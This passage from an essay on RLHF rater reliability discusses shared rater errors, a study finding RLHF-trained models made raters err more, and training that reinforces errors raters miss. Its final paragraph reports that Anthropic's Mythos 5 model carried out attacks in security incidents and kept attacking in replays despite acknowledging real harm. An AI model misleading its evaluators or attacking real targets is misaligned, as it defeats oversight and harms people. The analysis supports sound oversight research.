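The calculation fails when raters share a mistake. If the eight all prefer B because the same clever argument fooled them, their ratings count as only one, and the chance that A is better is about 82%. Agreement among reliable raters can also mislead. If three raters who are each right 85% of the time agree, the formula gives a 99.5% chance that they are right. But if something misleads every rater in the same way one time in ten, and each is still right 85% of the time overall, three who agree are only 88% likely to be right. The majority then can't be right more than 90% of the time,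 however many raters the company adds.

RLHF tends to produce mistakes that raters share. Wen and colleagues found that between 71% and 90% of their raters, depending on the task, made more errors after the model was trained with RLHF. The average accuracy of raters judging programs fell from 69% to 54%, which would cut the proper weight from 0.79 to 0.17. On one set of reading questions, accuracy fell to 41.5%, so the weight should have been negative, and a rater's approval should have counted against the answer. A company that had measured its raters' reliability before the training would have been using the wrong weights by the end.

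The survival rates would also be hard to obtain. Nobody can calculate one for judgments like those about the cardiac patients, and a rate based on old kinds of AI behavior may not apply to new kinds. The ranked predictors from the historical cases might suggest a starting point, but they are too uncertain to supply figures like 85% and 55%.

### Where the comparison with historical experts breaks down

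People who rate AI behaviour are in one respect worse placed than the historical experts, because training changes the AI system in whatever way raises its score. Training therefore tends to reinforce errors that raters overlook, even if nobody intends it. A virus does not adapt to experts' judgments of it, so a panel that is right about one 85% of the time can expect to stay roughly that accurate while the virus stays the same. Raters can't expect their accuracy to hold steady in this way, since the system changes in response to their ratings.

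Raters also have less time and less at stake than the experts. The scientists who wrote to the World Health Organization about airborne spread had studied the subject for years and signed their names. Raters are often anonymous and may spend a few minutes on each case. But their question is usually easier, since it takes less knowledge to say which of two answers is better than to forecast how many people will die. Many of their tasks are also routine enough for them to learn from experience, if the company tells them when they were wrong.

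Some ratings also express a taste rather than a forecast. If a rater prefers a shorter answer or a warmer tone, no later evidence can show that the preference was mistaken. Hindsight can correct the factual part of a rating, but a company that changed the rest would only be replacing the rater's values with its own.

The greatest advantage over the historical cases is that developers can put a model back into the same situation many times and change one detail. Anthropic did this after its security incidents, editing the record to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Its Mythos 5 model still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. That result, which Anthropic had within months, counts against the comforting explanation that the model had simply mistaken a real target for an exercise. Such replays can test claims about what caused an incident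 much faster than historical study can, but they can't show how much the incident will matter in ten years.
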